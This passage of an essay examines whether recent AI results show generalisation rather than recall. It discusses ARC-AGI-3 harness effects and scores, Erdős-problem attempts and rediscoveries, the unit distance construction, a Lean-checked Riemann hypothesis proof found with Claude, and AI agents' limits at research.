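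OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

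The rise from July to September came from a better model and a change of harness. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% under roughly the same conditions, a gain of 55 points. The new harness added another 37 points. It cannot have supplied stored answers, because the preserved reasoning contains only what the model worked out during the game.

The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a system with general intelligence should manage with its own notes, and the Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions for human players, who do not forget their reasoning after each move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, while in the Standard harness its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

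### Fewer actions than people

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, rather than measuring the share of games solved. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

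With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model has inferred a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

The way Astra played also looks like learning a rule. It wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take in which order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to search for routes through a maze game, added rules for fighting and for moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. Comparing future states in this way is planning in the strict sense, although the program did part of the planning outside the network.

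Counting actions measures only the experience gained during the test. Chollet's formula also divides by what the system brings to the test, which for Astra includes training on far more text and code than any person could read. ARC Prize tries to make this irrelevant by designing games that need only basic notions such as objects and movement. But a developer could train a model on thousands of other invented puzzle games, which would make the unpublished games much more similar to its training data. A high score would still show generalisation, because the answers would be new, but only to problems closer to those the model had trained on.

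ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games.

### Open problems that were already solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics have none of these artificial limits, and a solution can't be in the training data if nobody has found it, but it is hard to be sure that nobody has. Much of the evidence concerns problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. "Open" on that site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked for a published solution and didn't find one.

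Google DeepMind ran a mathematical agent on all 700 problems then marked open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent's own checks left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only under a misreading of the problem, which often made it trivial. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended problems.

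| Type of result | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| New solution | First known correct solution | 2 |
| Partial solution | First known answer to one part of the problem | 2 |
| Rediscovery | Correct solution that people later found in the literature | 4 |
| Literature find | The agent located a published solution | 5 |

So at most four of the 700 attempts produced anything new. The count was once nine, but it fell as experts found earlier solutions. Finding those solutions took longer than checking the proofs. A 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question, had answered one problem in a passing remark. Another problem was a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

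Feng and colleagues searched the agent's written reasoning to check that it had not copied the four rediscovered solutions. They could not rule out that it had learned them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Checking a proof by computer can't rule this out either, since it shows that an argument is correct but not where it came from.

Other people had announced such results too soon. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find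 an earlier one, though Barreto stresses that its argument closely follows earlier human work.

Even if a solution was already published, a model may have worked out the answer without having seen it. In that case, the achievement is the same as if nobody had solved the problem before. Rediscoveries are weak evidence of generalisation only because we cannot tell them apart from recall. Failures can also mislead, because the model might have done better with a different prompt. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

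Feng and colleagues say that none of the four new results would merit a research paper by itself, and one follows immediately from published theorems. They conclude that most of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

### The unit distance problem

That explanation cannot apply to the problem that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about $2n$ pairs. Because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, a point far enough from the edge also has twelve others at a distance of five spacings, so shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about $6n$ pairs. Distances that arise in more ways give still more pairs, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely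 slowly with $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and mathematicians generally believed it.

An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that do. Its construction uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The grids already connected the problem to number theory, because they depend on numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways. But according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied algebraic number theory to the problem before. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had written a paper like this, it would have deserved acceptance by a leading journal in the field.

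The tools came from people. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Gowers's later remark that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". The discovery that these tools fitted this problem was new, and so was the construction that made them work. Other mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove one version of another long-standing conjecture, about sums and products. If the connection had already been in the literature, specialists would probably have used it earlier.

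### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. This limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. A zero with real part $\beta$ adds fluctuations of size about $x^\beta$ to sums over the primes up to $x$. When $x$ is $10^{12}$, that is about 1 million for $\beta = 0.5$ and 16 million for $\beta = 0.6$.

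The proof was about 17 million lines long, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it is correct and proves the right statement. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that by 25 November, other researchers at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines. Most of the first version's length therefore came from how it was written.

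The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method builds a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point we want to count, so that each point counts several times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros counted in this way, so if it has a zero of multiplicity ten at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, which was one obstacle to using the method on the original hypothesis.

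Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude. It imitates multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to $x$, the chain has about $\sqrt{x}$ links. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out how the rest follows:

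1. The chains, together with results about Galois representations and other parts of modern number theory, show that certain sums over primes stay below about $x^{1/2}$ throughout ranges from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large $Y$.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push such a sum over the limit somewhere in one of these ranges, so there is none.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on one side of the line with a zero on the other, so there are none below 1/2 either.

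Much of the proof uses existing ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says that it appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and symmetry. The main new idea seems to be the use of a long chain of lifts in place of multiplicity. That judgement is provisional because nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof when Maier wrote.

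Neither recall of a finished proof nor blind search can explain this result. The blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) borrows a comparison with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book, and says that Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf. A footnote withdraws the wording because it suggests a lack of agency. The wording also makes the search sound too easy. If each of the proof's 76,000 lines had just two plausible versions, there would be $2^{76{,}000}$ books to search, a number with more than 22,000 digits. Lean helps enormously by rejecting wrong steps as soon as they appear, but it doesn't show which correct steps lead towards the goal.

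Some of that direction came from a person. Quanta Magazine reports that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence about what Claude and an expert can do together, and the unit distance result is better evidence about what a model can do by itself.

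### Inventing a training method

Models have done less well at AI research. In July 2026, researchers reported that AI agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research process. A second model, run in a different harness, failed in the same ways.

The company Prime Intellect tested whether agents could invent better ways of training a model. It gave the agents no internet access, in case existing proposals had been limiting their ideas. Even so, none produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something already published.

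The mathematics and machine learning results differ in more than subject, so they do not show that models can generalise in mathematics but not in machine learning. A proof checker quickly gives a definite answer, while a training experiment is slow and its result is noisy. Prime Intellect found that models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, skills that a proof hardly requires. The models it tested, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also publicly available, whereas OpenAI used an internal model for the unit distance problem.

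Requiring a fundamentally new method is also a demanding standard, and most human research projects presumably do not meet it either. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same budget and starting point. Even so, these results are evidence against the claim that success on open problems in mathematics carries over to research in general.

### Whether combining known ideas counts

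The mathematical results all use known techniques, but knowing the techniques does little to determine how to combine them into a proof. If a field has 1,000 techniques and a proof applies five of them in order, there are $10^{15}$ possible sequences, and the prover must still work out how to make each technique's result fit the next. Mathematicians also work largely with techniques that others invented, so a sceptic who describes the model's results as large-scale retrieval and recombination could describe much of their work the same way.

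It would also be inconsistent to fault the networks tested on SCAN for failing to combine familiar words and then dismiss a new combination of number theory and geometry as recall.

Still, the word loses most of its use if every new combination counts equally. The Erdős solution that follows immediately from published theorems is also a new combination. It is more informative to ask how far the combination was from anything already written, and whether people who knew the pieces had looked for it and failed. By both measures, the unit distance construction ranks far above the other Erdős results, since the problem had been famous for 80 years. The Riemann hypothesis had been open even longer, though the credit there is shared.

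These results are weaker evidence that a model can invent a concept that reorganises a field, as general relativity did. The chain of theta lifts might turn out to be such a concept. Mathematicians will be able to judge once they understand why it works.

### Attempts that nobody reports

A list of successes doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Feng and colleagues published their failures for this reason, on the advice of Terence Tao. They complain that arguments for AI speeding up science usually rest on positive examples alone. At their rate of four new results in 700 attempts, a company that tried 10,000 similar problems would get about 57, which would look impressive if announced without the failures. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. The 377 results from OpenAI are hard to interpret without knowing how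 many problems the company tried.

A single solution to a problem that was truly unsolved refutes the claim that models can only repeat stored answers, even if many failures went unreported. But to predict how a model will do on the next unfamiliar problem, a user also needs to know about the failures.

The objection applies only partly to the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had for decades named this one in advance as a warning sign. It therefore can't have been picked because a model had solved it. But a problem named in advance can still have many failed attempts behind it. Anthropic had earlier described one, in which Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis but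 failed and produced a smaller new result instead.
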